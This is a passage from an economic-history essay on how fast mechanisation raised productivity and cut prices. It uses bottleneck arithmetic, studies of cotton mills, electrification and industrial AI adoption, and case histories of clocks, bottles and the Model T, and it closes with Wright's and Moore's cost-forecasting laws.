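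The staff also looked for the most modern machine methods and the methods in use before power machinery, and did not try to draw a representative sample of either. The productivity gap between hand workshops in 1870 and ordinary factories in 1895 was therefore probably smaller than the gap in the report.

American manufacturing went from one method to the other over about a century, so that is the natural period for comparison. Around 1800 almost no manufacturing used powered machinery in this sense, and by 1904 establishments with power produced about 94 per cent of output by value. A productivity gain of 5.8 times over a hundred years is 1.8 per cent a year, close to the 1.6 per cent at which nail prices fell and only a little above the 1.3 per cent for watches.

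Actual productivity in American manufacturing grew more slowly than that. Atack and colleagues combine earlier estimates into a rough average of 1.5 per cent a year for the nineteenth century, which multiplies output per worker by about 4.4 over the century. They assume no growth before 1820, for lack of evidence, then 2.6 per cent a year from 1820 to 1860, 1.0 per cent for the 1860s and 1.4 per cent from 1870 to 1900. Even at the fastest of these rates, productivity takes 27 years to double.

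Even so, the two methods were far apart at any given moment. In the second regression, each extra year of age in a hand record adds about 0.6 per cent to the gap, so removing the average difference of 27 years would still leave the machine plants almost five times as productive. An American who bought handmade shoes one year and factory shoes the next may well have switched to shoes made with a fraction of the labour, but the trade as a whole changed only as fast as factories replaced shoemakers.

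The report therefore contains evidence of large differences between methods, but very little about timing. It has only one hand record and one machine record for each product, which don't establish an earlier trend, so nobody can calculate how many years ahead of trend a product was. Researchers need dated histories of particular firms and products for that, such as those of clocks, bottles and cars.

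### The bottleneck arithmetic

The unpowered operations matter for another reason: they can become a bottleneck. A general formula gives the size of the effect:

overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the original labour time that speeds up and k is how many times faster it becomes. For the chair with the faster saw, s is a half and k is 10. The chair now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original labour time, so the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast. Programmers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate the most a computer can gain from working on several parts of a problem at once.

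| Share of labour time that speeds up | Overall gain if it becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Mechanising more of the work (moving down the table) usually raises output more than further speeding up the part already mechanised (moving across it). A manufacturer who has made half the work ten times faster gains little by making that half a hundred times faster. Extending the original tenfold improvement to 90 per cent of the work would nearly triple output.

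The same formula implies that tasks taking up at least 86 per cent of the original working time must speed up or disappear for the labour in a product to fall to a seventh, as it did on average in the 1899 report. Factories used power for a far smaller share of operations, so they must also have saved a great deal of time on the unpowered ones. This fits the finding that power explains a minority of the gain.

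By the 1890s the remaining handwork had become a serious limit. Atack and colleagues calculate that tasks with steam or water power took up 52 per cent of the working time in the average machine plant. If engineers had made all those tasks ten times faster and changed nothing else, output per hour would have risen by a factor of about 1.9. If the tasks had taken no time at all, it would have risen by a factor of 2.1. (These figures treat the average plant as if it were a real one.)

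Some of the remaining time went on work that the factory system had created. A third of the tasks in the machine plants had no counterpart in the hand workshops, and they took 16 per cent of the working time. The hand tasks that disappeared had taken only 3 per cent. Stokers and engineers tended the engine. Foremen and inspectors were necessary because dozens of workers now handled each shoe and no single worker was responsible for the result. In the rake plant, cutting the iron took 2 minutes and 24 seconds per dozen rakes, while inspecting the rakes and overseeing the plant took 24 minutes.

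The simple formula can be too optimistic because it leaves out these new tasks, and too pessimistic because it leaves out any reorganisation of the slow steps. Carving a pair of lasts for every customer would have been a severe bottleneck for a shoe factory, but standard sizes made that step unnecessary. Similarly, when AI produces computer code faster than people can check it, checking may stay as slow as before, or someone may find a way to do less of it.

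Reorganisation takes time, though, and meanwhile a new machine may produce much less than it eventually will. Three later bodies of research examine this delay in cotton mills, electrified factories and plants that use AI.

### Cotton mills in France

Until the late eighteenth century, people usually spun cotton at home. The machines that British inventors developed from the 1760s, many of them driven by water, made it worthwhile to gather spinners in one building. Hardly anyone had experience of running such a mill, so owners had to work out how to lay out the building, keep many machines running and get workers to arrive on time.

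In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2020) studied how French manufacturers coped with mechanisation. They used archives to compile plant-level records of mechanised cotton spinning from around 1800 and around 1840. They did the same for metalworking and papermaking, where new techniques also appeared but people had long worked in plants.

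In the early records, the productivity of cotton mills was low on average and varied enormously, even though all the mills used the new machines. By 1840 average productivity had risen strongly, mainly because the least productive mills had disappeared. Metalworking and papermaking did not follow this pattern. The three economists conclude that cotton spinners were learning by trial and error how to run factories, and that later entrants could copy the arrangements that had worked.

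An industry can become much more productive even if its best mills don't improve. Suppose half of all working hours are in mills that spin 10 kilograms of yarn per hour of work and half are in mills that spin 2, so the average is 6. If copies of the better mills replace the worse ones, the average rises to 10, a gain of 67 per cent.

War and blockade disrupted French trade in the years between the two sets of records, which might have forced weak firms to close for reasons unrelated to learning. The other two industries are a useful comparison because they operated in the same decades, but the disruption did not affect all three in exactly the same way. Cotton spinners depended on imported raw cotton and competed with British yarn. The comparison therefore makes learning a more plausible explanation but does not settle the question.

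The differences in productivity between mills matter most for judging how sudden the jump was. Looking only at the best French mill in 1800 would suggest a revolution in productivity, but the average mill took the next four decades to catch up.

### From shafts to wires

Electrification is the best-known example of delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shafts turned all day, however many machines were running. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could drive them, and a breakdown could stop an entire floor.

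Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how American manufacturers replaced this system in stages. At first, many put a big electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine.

The early stages saved some fuel, but fuel for power was a small part of most manufacturers' costs. The larger savings came once factories had removed all the shafts. Machines could then stand in the order the work passed through them. Factories no longer needed several floors around a central engine, so companies could build light single-storey plants, with cranes moving overhead where the belts had been. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the ones next to it.

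*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) dates the delay between the arrival of electric power and the rise in factory productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share passed half only around 1920. Total factor productivity in manufacturing then grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, which over ten years adds more than 60 per cent to its level. In David's statistical analysis, the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of that acceleration.

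He thought the wait was largely rational. A mill with sound walls and a working steam engine was cheap to keep running, and its owner had little reason to demolish it for a better layout. New industries and new buildings electrified first. Power also had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design a factory without shafts.

The statistical evidence is less certain than the dates. Industries that installed many motors in the 1920s were often also building new plants, which bring other improvements, so the motors may not account for all of the gains. About forty years passed between the first power station and the surge in productivity. Growth then stayed higher for years, with no single year standing out.

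### AI in American plants

Some economists expect AI to follow a similar path, called a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips while firms pay for reorganisation, then climbs above its old level. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with US Census Bureau data in a preliminary paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*.

The study uses two sets of data. The first combines answers about AI use in 2017 with production records from 2012 to 2017 for about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The second is a compulsory 2021 survey of individual plants, with a 68 per cent response rate. Because managers often do not know what is inside their software, the 2021 survey included two sets of questions about AI. One covered business functions such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and the other covered specific technologies, including machine vision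 and AI-enabled robots. By 2021 about 23 per cent of plants used AI, though usually in a limited way.

Plants that used more AI were slightly less productive, after allowing for size, other digital technology and many other characteristics. An increase of one standard deviation in the researchers' index of AI use, a typical difference between plants, was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity.

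The comparison could understate the damage if well-run plants adopted AI first, since their other strengths would hide part of it. McElheran and colleagues therefore also used a method like the one with the list of verbs, isolating the differences in AI use that arose because some businesses lacked AI skills. Among businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on having those skills, they estimate that adoption reduced productivity by roughly 44 per cent.

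That is an extraordinary loss, and the researchers do not claim that it is typical. The estimate excludes the digitally advanced companies that would have adopted AI anyway and were best prepared for it. It also relies on the assumption that a lack of AI skills affects productivity only through the use of AI, but a plant without such skills may differ from its competitors in many other ways.

Evidence from inside the plants makes some loss easier to believe. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods between production steps, as manufacturers do when they cannot rely on a process to run smoothly. They also bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had served them well, such as regular performance reviews and production targets that everyone on the floor knew. They gave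 up these routines before they had a working replacement.

Later results were better. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 per cent over four years, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent. One cannot subtract the early loss from the later productivity gain, because the loss is in total factor productivity and the gain is in output per hour. The later figures also cover only businesses that survived. If AI contributed to some of the failures, as bad organisation seems to have done at many French cotton mills, the average result of adopting it was worse than these figures.

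A single plant's losses may overstate the losses to its owner. In companies with several plants, labour productivity was an estimated 40 per cent higher at sites that did not use AI themselves but whose firm used it elsewhere. One explanation is that a system trained at one site produces knowledge that the others can use for free. This estimate comes from the same kind of method as the 44 per cent loss and deserves the same caution.

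So far the study supports the initial dip of the J better than the later rise. The researchers do not know in which year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they cannot tell when the average adopter began to see a net gain. The AI was also mostly software that makes predictions from a company's own data, from before large language models came into general use. A newer system that needs less specialised skill to install might cause a smaller dip, but it would still be installed in plants whose layout, routines and staffing suit the old way of working, and the average plant in the survey was 29 years old.

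## Case histories of clocks, bottles and cars

Clocks, glass bottles and the Ford Model T are among the fastest documented cases of mechanisation. In the bottle and car factories, a new machine or layout cut the labour in one operation by about 90 per cent almost at once. Clock and car prices fell more gradually, by roughly 10 per cent a year for years, while the price of bottles hardly moved.

### Eli Terry's wooden clocks

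Around 1800 Eli Terry, a clockmaker in Plymouth, Connecticut, cut wooden clock wheels with a saw and a jack-knife. He started one or two dozen clocks at a time. Two or three times a year he crossed the Hudson with a few finished movements and sold them without cases for about $25 each. These details come from Chauncey Jerome's *History of the American Clock Business for the Past Sixty Years* (1860). Jerome worked for Terry as a young man and later owned what he called the largest clock factory in the world.

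In 1807 Terry bought an old mill and equipped it to make clocks by machine. About the same time, a group of men in nearby Waterbury gave him what Jerome calls "a large contract". Economic historians, including John Joseph Murphy in *Entrepreneurship in the Establishment of the American Clock Industry* (1966), give the terms as 4,000 wooden movements within three years, at $4 each. Terry's neighbours doubted that he could sell even the 200 or so clocks he was then making each year. At that rate, the order would have taken him 20 years.

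Terry's son Henry later wrote that his father spent much of the first year building machinery, made the first thousand movements in the second year and the other 3,000 in the third. After the first year, the mill had almost nothing to sell. Two years later, its annual output was about fifteen times the old level. Nobody recorded the hours worked, but output per hour must have risen by less than that because Terry had taken on workmen.

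The accounts are harder to reconcile on price. Jerome writes that competition after 1810 pushed the price of a bare movement down from $10 to $5, but the contract price of $4 was both lower and earlier. The most likely explanation is that Terry's customers supplied the materials and did the selling, so the $4 paid only for his work, whereas the original $25 had to cover everything, including his days on the road. Comparing the two figures directly therefore overstates the fall, at 84 per cent in seven or eight years. The price to households fell far less. In 1812 two men from Plymouth were still selling movements in New Jersey for about $20, and the buyer then had to pay a joiner nearly as much again for a seven-foot case.

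The next large fall in price came from a new design. In 1814 Terry invented a small wooden shelf clock with its own case. A few years later Jerome sold some door to door for $18 each, less than half of what a complete clock had cost in 1812. Part of that fall was due to the return of peace, since the War of 1812 had made almost everything expensive. Terry and Seth Thomas, a former workman who paid $1,000 for the right to copy the design, each made about 6,000 clocks a year at first and 10,000 or 12,000 later. Elsewhere in the same book, Jerome contradicts the higher figure by saying that no factory ever made more than 10,000 wooden clocks in a year. He was writing from memory in his late sixties, so his round numbers should be treated as approximate.

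### Jerome's brass clocks

Wooden clocks had limits that more machinery could not remove. The wood had to season for a year, and the wheels swelled at sea, which ruled out exports. Brass clocks did not have these faults, but they cost about $20. They ran for eight days on one winding, and clockmakers assumed that a brass clock had to be an eight-day clock.

In 1837 Jerome was in Richmond, Virginia, collecting debts during a financial panic that had stopped most of the trade, when he thought of making a cheap brass clock that would run for one day. His brother Noble worked out the movement, and they were selling the clock in 1838. By 1840 Jerome was charging a dealer $6 for it, and the dealer's pedlars were getting $15 to $20. Rival firms copied the clock "one after another", as Jerome puts it, and by the mid-1850s the price of a complete clock had fallen to $1.50 or $2.

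By then, according to Jerome, the movement and the case each cost him less than 50 cents, the weights about 13 cents, packing 10, the zinc dial less than 5 and the decorated glass panel about 4. The total was less than $1.32, so the low price did not come from makers selling at a loss.

The clock case shows how the savings came about. One man sawed pine boards to length, choosing the cuts so that the knotty pieces could go into packing boxes. Other workers split the boards to width, planed them and ran them through a cutter that gave the front its S-shaped curve. The curved pieces nested, so a workman could glue veneer onto a dozen at a time and clamp them in one stack. A rotating wheel with the same curve, covered in sandpaper, then smoothed them. Jerome kept material for 10,000 cases in progress at once. By 1855 he paid 20 cents for the labour on a case, down from $1.75. He reckoned a cabinet-maker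 could not have built one for less than $5.

In the movement shop, three men could stamp and cut all the wheels for 500 clocks in a day. Each clock had eight to ten wheels, so each man could make about 1,300 to 1,700 wheels a day.

Cheap brass clocks could also cross the Atlantic. When Jerome shipped his first cargoes to England in 1842, customs officers had the right to buy any goods at the declared value plus 10 per cent, a rule meant to catch importers who understated their prices. The officers thought Jerome's figures were absurdly low and bought two whole shipments before they accepted that the clocks really were that cheap.

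### Japy's watch movements

Machine production of timepieces had begun a generation before Terry, in the Jura mountains on the border of France and Switzerland. According to *Time for a Change?*, Davies's history of the decline of British watchmaking, Georges Frédéric Japy had by 1777 designed machine tools and a production line for rough watch movements that needed only semi-skilled workers. By 1800 his works made 100,000 movements a year. For comparison, the whole Geneva trade had produced some 85,000 watches a year in the 1770s or 1780s, and the thousands of outworkers around Clerkenwell in London made almost 200,000 a year in the 1790s.

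Skilled finishers in Geneva still had to fit and adjust each rough movement by hand, so Japy's machines sped up the early steps and left finishing as the bottleneck. Davies gives no prices for Japy's movements, and he says Swiss watches were cheap partly because of lower wages and a simpler layout. Swiss and French makers had also given up the fusee, a grooved cone with a tiny chain that evened out the pull of the mainspring. English makers kept it although it was expensive and often broke. We therefore don't know how much of the price difference came from Japy's machines.

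Making an entire watch by machine took much longer. The Waltham company in Massachusetts needed 24 working days of labour per watch in 1854 and 1.37 days in 1907. Productivity rose faster for some parts than for whole watches. In 1850 a worker cut 1,200 to 1,500 watch screws a day. By 1885 a Waltham worker tending six machines made 50,000 to 60,000, about 40 times as many. Even then, American factories finished and assembled their watches by hand.

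### The pendulum and the price of accuracy

The most abrupt improvement in clocks was in their accuracy. In 1656 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens built the first pendulum clock. Earlier mechanical clocks had no natural rhythm, so their speed varied with friction and driving force, and they commonly drifted by about 15 minutes a day. *A Walk Through Time*, from the American standards agency NIST, puts the error of Huygens's clock at less than a minute a day and that of his later versions at less than ten seconds.

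There is much less evidence about cost. The London valuations begin only in 1685 and cover watches, which cannot use a pendulum. The pendulum gave clockmakers no obvious way to save labour, since they still needed wheels cut by hand. It was probably not very expensive either, because many owners had one fitted to an existing clock. If a clock cost about the same before and after, its quality-adjusted price fell sharply in the late 1650s. The size of the fall depends on how much extra a buyer would have paid for a clock that lost one minute a day instead of fifteen. Astronomers would have paid a great deal for that accuracy, though most households would probably have paid rather little.

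Accuracy kept improving after the jump. George Graham's clocks were accurate to one second a day in 1721, and Siegmund Riefler's to a hundredth of a second a day in 1889. But clocks became common in ordinary homes only when Terry and Jerome made ones far less accurate than Graham's, about a century and a half after Huygens.

### The automatic bottle machine

Before 1890, American glassworkers blew nearly all bottles by mouth, in teams called shops. A typical shop had three skilled men and four helpers, many of them children. Several changes prepared the way for full automation. Furnaces that supplied molten glass continuously came into use in the United States around 1888. Semi-automatic machines, which workers still had to feed with glass, made petroleum-jelly jars from 1893 and narrow-necked bottles by 1901.

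Michael Owens built a machine that carried out the whole process of making a bottle. Its arms sucked glass from the furnace into a mould, moved the half-formed bottle to a second mould and blew it to shape with compressed air. The engineering society ASME's *Owens AR Bottle Machine* dates the first commercially successful model to 1903. The bottle collectors' federation FOHBC (2010) gives 1905, when serious production began.

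A widely repeated comparison credits an early machine with 17,280 bottles in 24 hours, using two-man crews on 12-hour shifts, against 2,880 a day from a hand shop of six men and boys. The arithmetic is as follows:

machine: 17,280 ÷ 4 worker-shifts = 4,320 bottles per worker-shift

hand: 2,880 ÷ 6 worker-shifts = 480 bottles per worker-shift

That is nine times as many, but the shifts differed in length. *Productivity of Labor in the Glass Industry* (Stern, 1927), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives eight and a half hours as the regular working day for bottle-makers in 1899. On that basis, the machine crew made 360 bottles per hour of work and the hand shop about 56, so labour productivity rose by a factor of 6.4.

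The comparison seems realistic for pint bottles, judging by Stern's own figures. He estimates that a hand shop of seven workers could make pint whisky flasks at a rate of 0.357 gross (a gross is 144) per worker-hour, or 2,880 bottles per shop in an eight-hour day. The best machines of the mid-1920s made 7.4 times as many of these flasks per worker-hour. For four-ounce medicine bottles the factor was 41, partly because a machine could blow several small bottles on each arm. Hardly anyone still made these bottles by hand when Stern collected his data, so most of his figures for hand work are the opinions of experienced blowers and employers about what a good shop could do in ideal conditions.

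The same comparison puts the cost of a gross of bottles at $1.80 by hand and 10 to 12 cents by machine, a fall of 93 or 94 per cent. Costs could fall further than hours because machine-minders replaced blowers, some of whom earned $50 to $75 a week. The figures seem to cover labour alone, since they resemble Stern's estimates for blowing labour, which for the pint flask were $1.79 by hand and 18.5 cents by machine at 1925 wages. They also deserve some suspicion because, according to the University of Toledo's *Owens the Innovator*, the Owens company was handing out a pamphlet around 1905 that compared hand and machine costs to sell its machine.

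If buyers had received that whole saving, the average bottle would have lost more than half its price. Census figures in Stern show nothing of the kind:

| | 1899 | 1904 | 1909 | 1914 | 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles and jars made (million gross) | 7.8 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Average value per gross | $2.79 | $2.80 | $2.93 | $2.70 | $3.86 |
| Value relative to other manufactured goods (1899 = 100) | 100 | 91 | 84 | 75 | 68 |

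In the first ten years of the Owens machine, the nominal price of a gross of bottles fell by ten cents. Between 1899 and 1914, the price of bottles relative to other manufactured goods fell by 1.9 per cent a year, a little faster than that of nails had over the long run. These prices are averages across many kinds of bottle, so a shift towards larger or better ones could hide some of the fall.

A better explanation is that most factories did not have the Owens machine. Its owners licensed it only to selected manufacturers, and Stern believes that without these restrictions it would have displaced the older methods at once. In 1917, American plants still ran 428 semi-automatic machines alongside 200 Owens machines. That year a rival device for dropping measured gobs of glass into a mould came onto the market, and over the next eight years manufacturers used it to make most of their semi-automatic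 machines fully automatic. The Owens machine also did little to reduce the cost of glass, fuel, sorting and packing.

Output per worker in the whole bottle industry rose from 274 gross a year in 1899 to 1,200 in 1925, a factor of 4.4. Productivity in blowing alone rose by a larger factor for every bottle in Stern's list.

The machine kept improving after its debut. Early on it made 17,280 bottles a day, or 12 a minute. The AR model, which took nine more years of design work, averaged 35 a minute. The biggest machines of 1920 could reach 320 a minute, according to *making glass bottles*, though that is a maximum and presumably for small bottles.

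### Ford's Model T

Henry Ford introduced the Model T in October 1908, at $850 for the touring car. He soon decided to make no other model. In 1910 he moved production to a new plant at Highland Park, near Detroit, where engineers filled the floors with machine tools that each did one job on one part. Workers still assembled the cars much as before, bringing parts to a frame that stood in one place.

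The first moving line, in the spring of 1913, made magnetos, which supplied the spark for the engine. A man at a bench had needed 15 to 20 minutes to assemble one. Ford's engineers divided the job among 29 men along a sliding surface, and the labour per magneto fell to 13 minutes and 10 seconds. After they raised the surface to a better height and used a chain to set the pace, the labour per magneto fell to five minutes.

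They then tried the same idea on the chassis. Two journalists, Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote, published the factory's records in *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (1915):

| Date | Arrangement | Labour time per chassis |
|---|---|---|
| August 1913 | Chassis stands still, carriers bring the parts | 12 h 28 min |
| Soon afterwards | Rope and windlass drag the chassis past the parts | 5 h 50 min |
| 7 October 1913 | 140 men at places along a moving line | 2 h 57 min |
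| 1 December 1913 | Longer line, 177 men | 2 h 38 min |
| 30 April 1914 | Lines driven by a chain | 1 h 33 min |

In about eight months, the labour in this operation fell by 88 per cent. The price of the car changed at a different tempo. David Hounshell gives the figures in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984):

| Year | Price of touring car | Model Ts sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | $850 | 6,000 |
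| 1909 | $950 | 12,000 |
| 1910 | $780 | 19,000 |
| 1911 | $690 | 40,000 |
| 1912 | $600 | 79,000 |
| 1913 | $550 | 183,000 |
| 1914 | $490 | 261,000 |
| 1915 | $440 | 355,000 |
| 1916 | $360 | 577,000 |

Ford's price fell by 12.8 per cent a year from 1909 to 1913, before the moving chassis line could have had any effect, and by 13.2 per cent a year from 1913 to 1916. The year the assembly line arrived therefore can't be identified from the prices alone. Counting from 1908 lowers the first rate to 8.3 per cent, because Ford raised the price in 1909. Adjusting for inflation adds two or three percentage points to each rate.

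The main reason is that final assembly of the chassis was a small part of the cost of a car. Ford's workers earned about $2.34 for a nine-hour day in 1913, or 26 cents an hour. The line saved just under 11 hours per car, worth $2.84 at that wage, or half a per cent of the car's price. Labour also became more expensive in January 1914, when Ford raised basic pay to $5 a day, largely because so many men were quitting.

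The assembly line saved more than those few dollars. Engineers extended the method to engines, axles and other parts over the following months, and faster assembly let the same building turn out many more cars, which spread the cost of its machinery. These gains came one department at a time and added to the savings from specialised tools, which had been lowering the price since 1910. Many sudden changes in different parts of the factory added up to a steady decline in price, which is why researchers who fit cost curves use the Model T as a standard example.

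Part of the smoothness reflects Ford's pricing decisions. In August 1916 he cut the price from $440 to $360 although he could have sold every car at the old price, and two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued him over the profits he was giving up. The price of the touring car rose during the inflation after the First World War, then fell to $290 by the end of 1924. Consumer prices had risen by more than half since 1916, so in real terms the car cost about half as much as it had eight years earlier.

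### What the cases have in common

Converted to yearly rates, the measures with usable dates compare as follows:

| Case | Change | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome's brass clock, factory price | $6 to $1.50–2 | 1840 to about 1855 | −7 to −9% |
| Waltham watch, labour | 24 to 1.37 days | 1854–1907 | −5.3% |
| Bottles, output per worker | 274 to 1,200 gross | 1899–1925 | +5.8% |
| Bottles, price relative to other manufactures | 100 to 75 | 1899–1914 | −1.9% |
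| Model T, price | $950 to $360 | 1909–1916 | −12.9% |

The prices of brass clocks and the Model T fell several times as fast as those of nails or eighteenth-century watches. At these rates, the price of a Model T halved in about 5 years and the price of a brass clock in 7.5 to 9.5 years.

In most of these cases the manufacturer changed the product to suit the machine. Terry shrank the clock until it fitted on a shelf, Jerome settled for a movement that ran for one day, and Ford stopped offering a choice of models. Customers lost something each time, such as a clock that needed winding only once a week, but generally did not mind at the lower price. Mechanising the old product unchanged would have been harder, as it was for the English watchmakers who kept the fusee.

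Standard parts mattered for clocks, watches and cars because they saved labour in final assembly. When parts vary a little, somebody has to file each one until it fits. The Roots of Progress' *Did the Industrial Revolution decrease costs or increase quality?* argues that precise parts used to be a luxury, which armies bought so that soldiers could repair guns in the field. Machine tools made precision cheap, and manufacturers of ordinary goods then adopted it because it sped up assembly. Ford's line could not have moved at a set pace if workers had needed to file parts to fit. This explanation does not apply to Owens's bottle machine, because a bottle has only one part. The machine's success depended more on a continuous supply of glass at the right temperature.

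All the manufacturers could also sell far more than anyone had sold before, though this was clearer afterwards than at the time. In 1807 Jerome's guardian advised him to stay out of clockmaking because the country would soon be full of clocks. Terry's contract guaranteed a sale before he spent a year on machinery. Without a buyer for thousands of clocks, that year would have been a poor investment, as Highland Park would have been, on a much larger scale, without a mass market for cars. Lower prices then enlarged the market, and the extra sales paid for more machinery.

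### The trouble with famous successes

People remember Terry, Owens and Ford because their methods worked. A forecaster estimating how often such jumps happen would also need to count the failed attempts, and these histories include many. Jerome names more than a dozen Connecticut clockmakers who failed or gave up. He had cut the price of his own simplest clock to 75 cents, but his company collapsed within months of the showman P. T. Barnum joining it in 1855, and he lost everything he owned.

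In watchmaking, Pierre Frédéric Ingold tried to do in London in 1842 what Japy had done in the Jura. He wanted to raise £250,000 for a factory that would make about 300 watches a day. Craftsmen broke its windows, and Parliament rejected the bill to establish the company. Davies reports that experts who later studied Ingold's machines concluded that they could not have made a complete watch straight away, but would have sped up the making of most parts. A Birmingham firm that bought the machinery of a defunct American watch factory in the 1870s lasted a year or two. Few histories of mass production mention either venture.

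The choice of which figure to quote adds a second bias. A writer who wants a dramatic number can quote the 88 per cent fall in labour per chassis and leave out the price of the car, or quote the figure for medicine bottles instead of the one for whisky flasks.

Stern's survey partly corrects for this, because it covers 23 glass products, including less celebrated ones. The best machines of the 1920s raised output per hour of work about 31-fold for light bulbs and 14-fold for thin blown tumblers. The gain was 2.3- to 2.6-fold for window glass, 1.6-fold for polished plate glass, and only 1.4-fold for oil-lamp chimneys, which had had a semi-automatic machine since 1894. The median gain was about eight-fold. The sample still favours successes, because Stern could compare only articles that somebody had managed to make by machine. Most pressed glassware, especially novelties, still came from hand-worked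 or semi-automatic presses.

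## Cost curves fitted across many technologies

Stern compared 23 glass products, but he had only two data points for each, one for production by hand and one for production by machine. To judge whether a fall in cost is unusual, a forecaster needs a yearly record and a rule for extending it. Researchers have since fitted such rules to the costs of more than 60 technologies, from beer to transistors, and tested them on years whose costs were already known. Simple rules forecast most of these costs reasonably well, but the researchers could not establish that making more of a product causes its cost to fall.

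### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright (not the Carroll Wright of the 1899 labour study) reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell in a regular way as the manufacturer built more of the same design. Wright's law extends this pattern to other products:

unit cost = A × X^(−a)

Here X is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, A is the cost of the first unit, and a is a constant for each product. Whenever X doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−a). The learning rate is the percentage fall per doubling:

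learning rate = 1 − 2^(−a)

If the exponent a is 0.322, 2^(−a) is 0.8 and the learning rate is 20 per cent, so the 200th unit costs 80 per cent as much as the 100th. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) describes this as a typical published value. Unit cost falls by about half with each tenfold increase in cumulative output, because a tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings and 0.8 to the power 3.32 is 0.48. A factory that has made 100 units must make about 900 more to halve its unit cost, and then about 9,000 more to halve it again.

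Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chip company Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised version applies to the cost of any product and depends only on time:

unit cost = B × e^(−bt)

B is the starting cost, t is the number of years and b is the yearly rate of decline. The cost falls by the same percentage every year, which may be 2 per cent or 40 per cent. Forecasters use both laws widely, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024).

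The Ford Model T shows how the two measures differ. Between 1909 and 1916 its price fell from $950 to $360 while cumulative sales rose from 18,000 to 1.53 million, which is 6.4 doublings. The learning rate was 14 per cent, or 16 to 17 per cent after inflation, which is no better than the typical figure. (Counting from 1908, when the car cost $850, gives only 10 per cent before inflation.) The price still fell by 12.9 per cent a year because cumulative sales doubled about every 13 months.

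### Why the two laws usually agree

Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that X = X₀e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives:

unit cost = A × (X₀e^(gt))^(−a) = (A × X₀^(−a)) × e^(−agt)

The part in brackets is a constant, so this is Moore's law with b = a × g. Both laws fit the cost data for such a product equally well.

For solar panels, for example, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that a is 0.380 and g is 0.318. Their product is 0.121, the same as the rate of decline the researchers measured directly, which is equivalent to 11.4 per cent a year.

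This works even when production grows unevenly, because adding up many years of output evens out the good and bad years. In Lafond and colleagues' data on the plastic PVC, the standard deviation of the growth rate was about 14 percentage points for yearly output but only 2.4 points for cumulative output.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if the growth of production changed. If a product has a 20 per cent learning rate and its cumulative production doubles every three years, its cost falls by 7.2 per cent a year. If production then sped up until the total doubled every year, the cost would fall by 20 per cent a year under Wright's law but still by 7.2 per cent under Moore's. The choice of law therefore matters a great deal for any product whose output might suddenly surge, as some forecasters expect of robots.

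### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on production and on cost or price. They used hindcasting. For each year in a record, they fitted every rule to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

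| Rule | What unit cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a one-year delay | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production | Worse at long horizons |
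| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, inconsistent errors |

The Nordhaus rule, from the economist who also estimated the historical costs of light and computation, fitted past data well but forecast badly. It used two factors to explain every fall in cost, which made it flexible enough to fit noise in the data. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their final ranking.

Goddard's rule did not do much worse than Wright's law, even though it accounts only for economies of scale (the savings from producing more in a given year) and not for learning. A good part of what people call learning may therefore be the advantage of large factories.

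The differences between the rules were small. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between products as between rules, so the choice of product matters more to a forecaster than the choice of rule.

Errors also grew the further ahead the forecast looked. The study measures error on a logarithmic scale, and the square root of that error typically rose by 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew by more with each additional year. For example, the study used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. Its central estimate was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was a factor of two either way after a decade and a factor of about five after two decades.

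Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Wright's law and Moore's law with 51 products. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by supplying the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, yet its forecasts were only slightly more accurate. The two laws' errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction, as expected when production grows smoothly. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier study by Alberth that found Wright's law far better, so the result may depend on the products and the statistical method.

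### A random walk with drift

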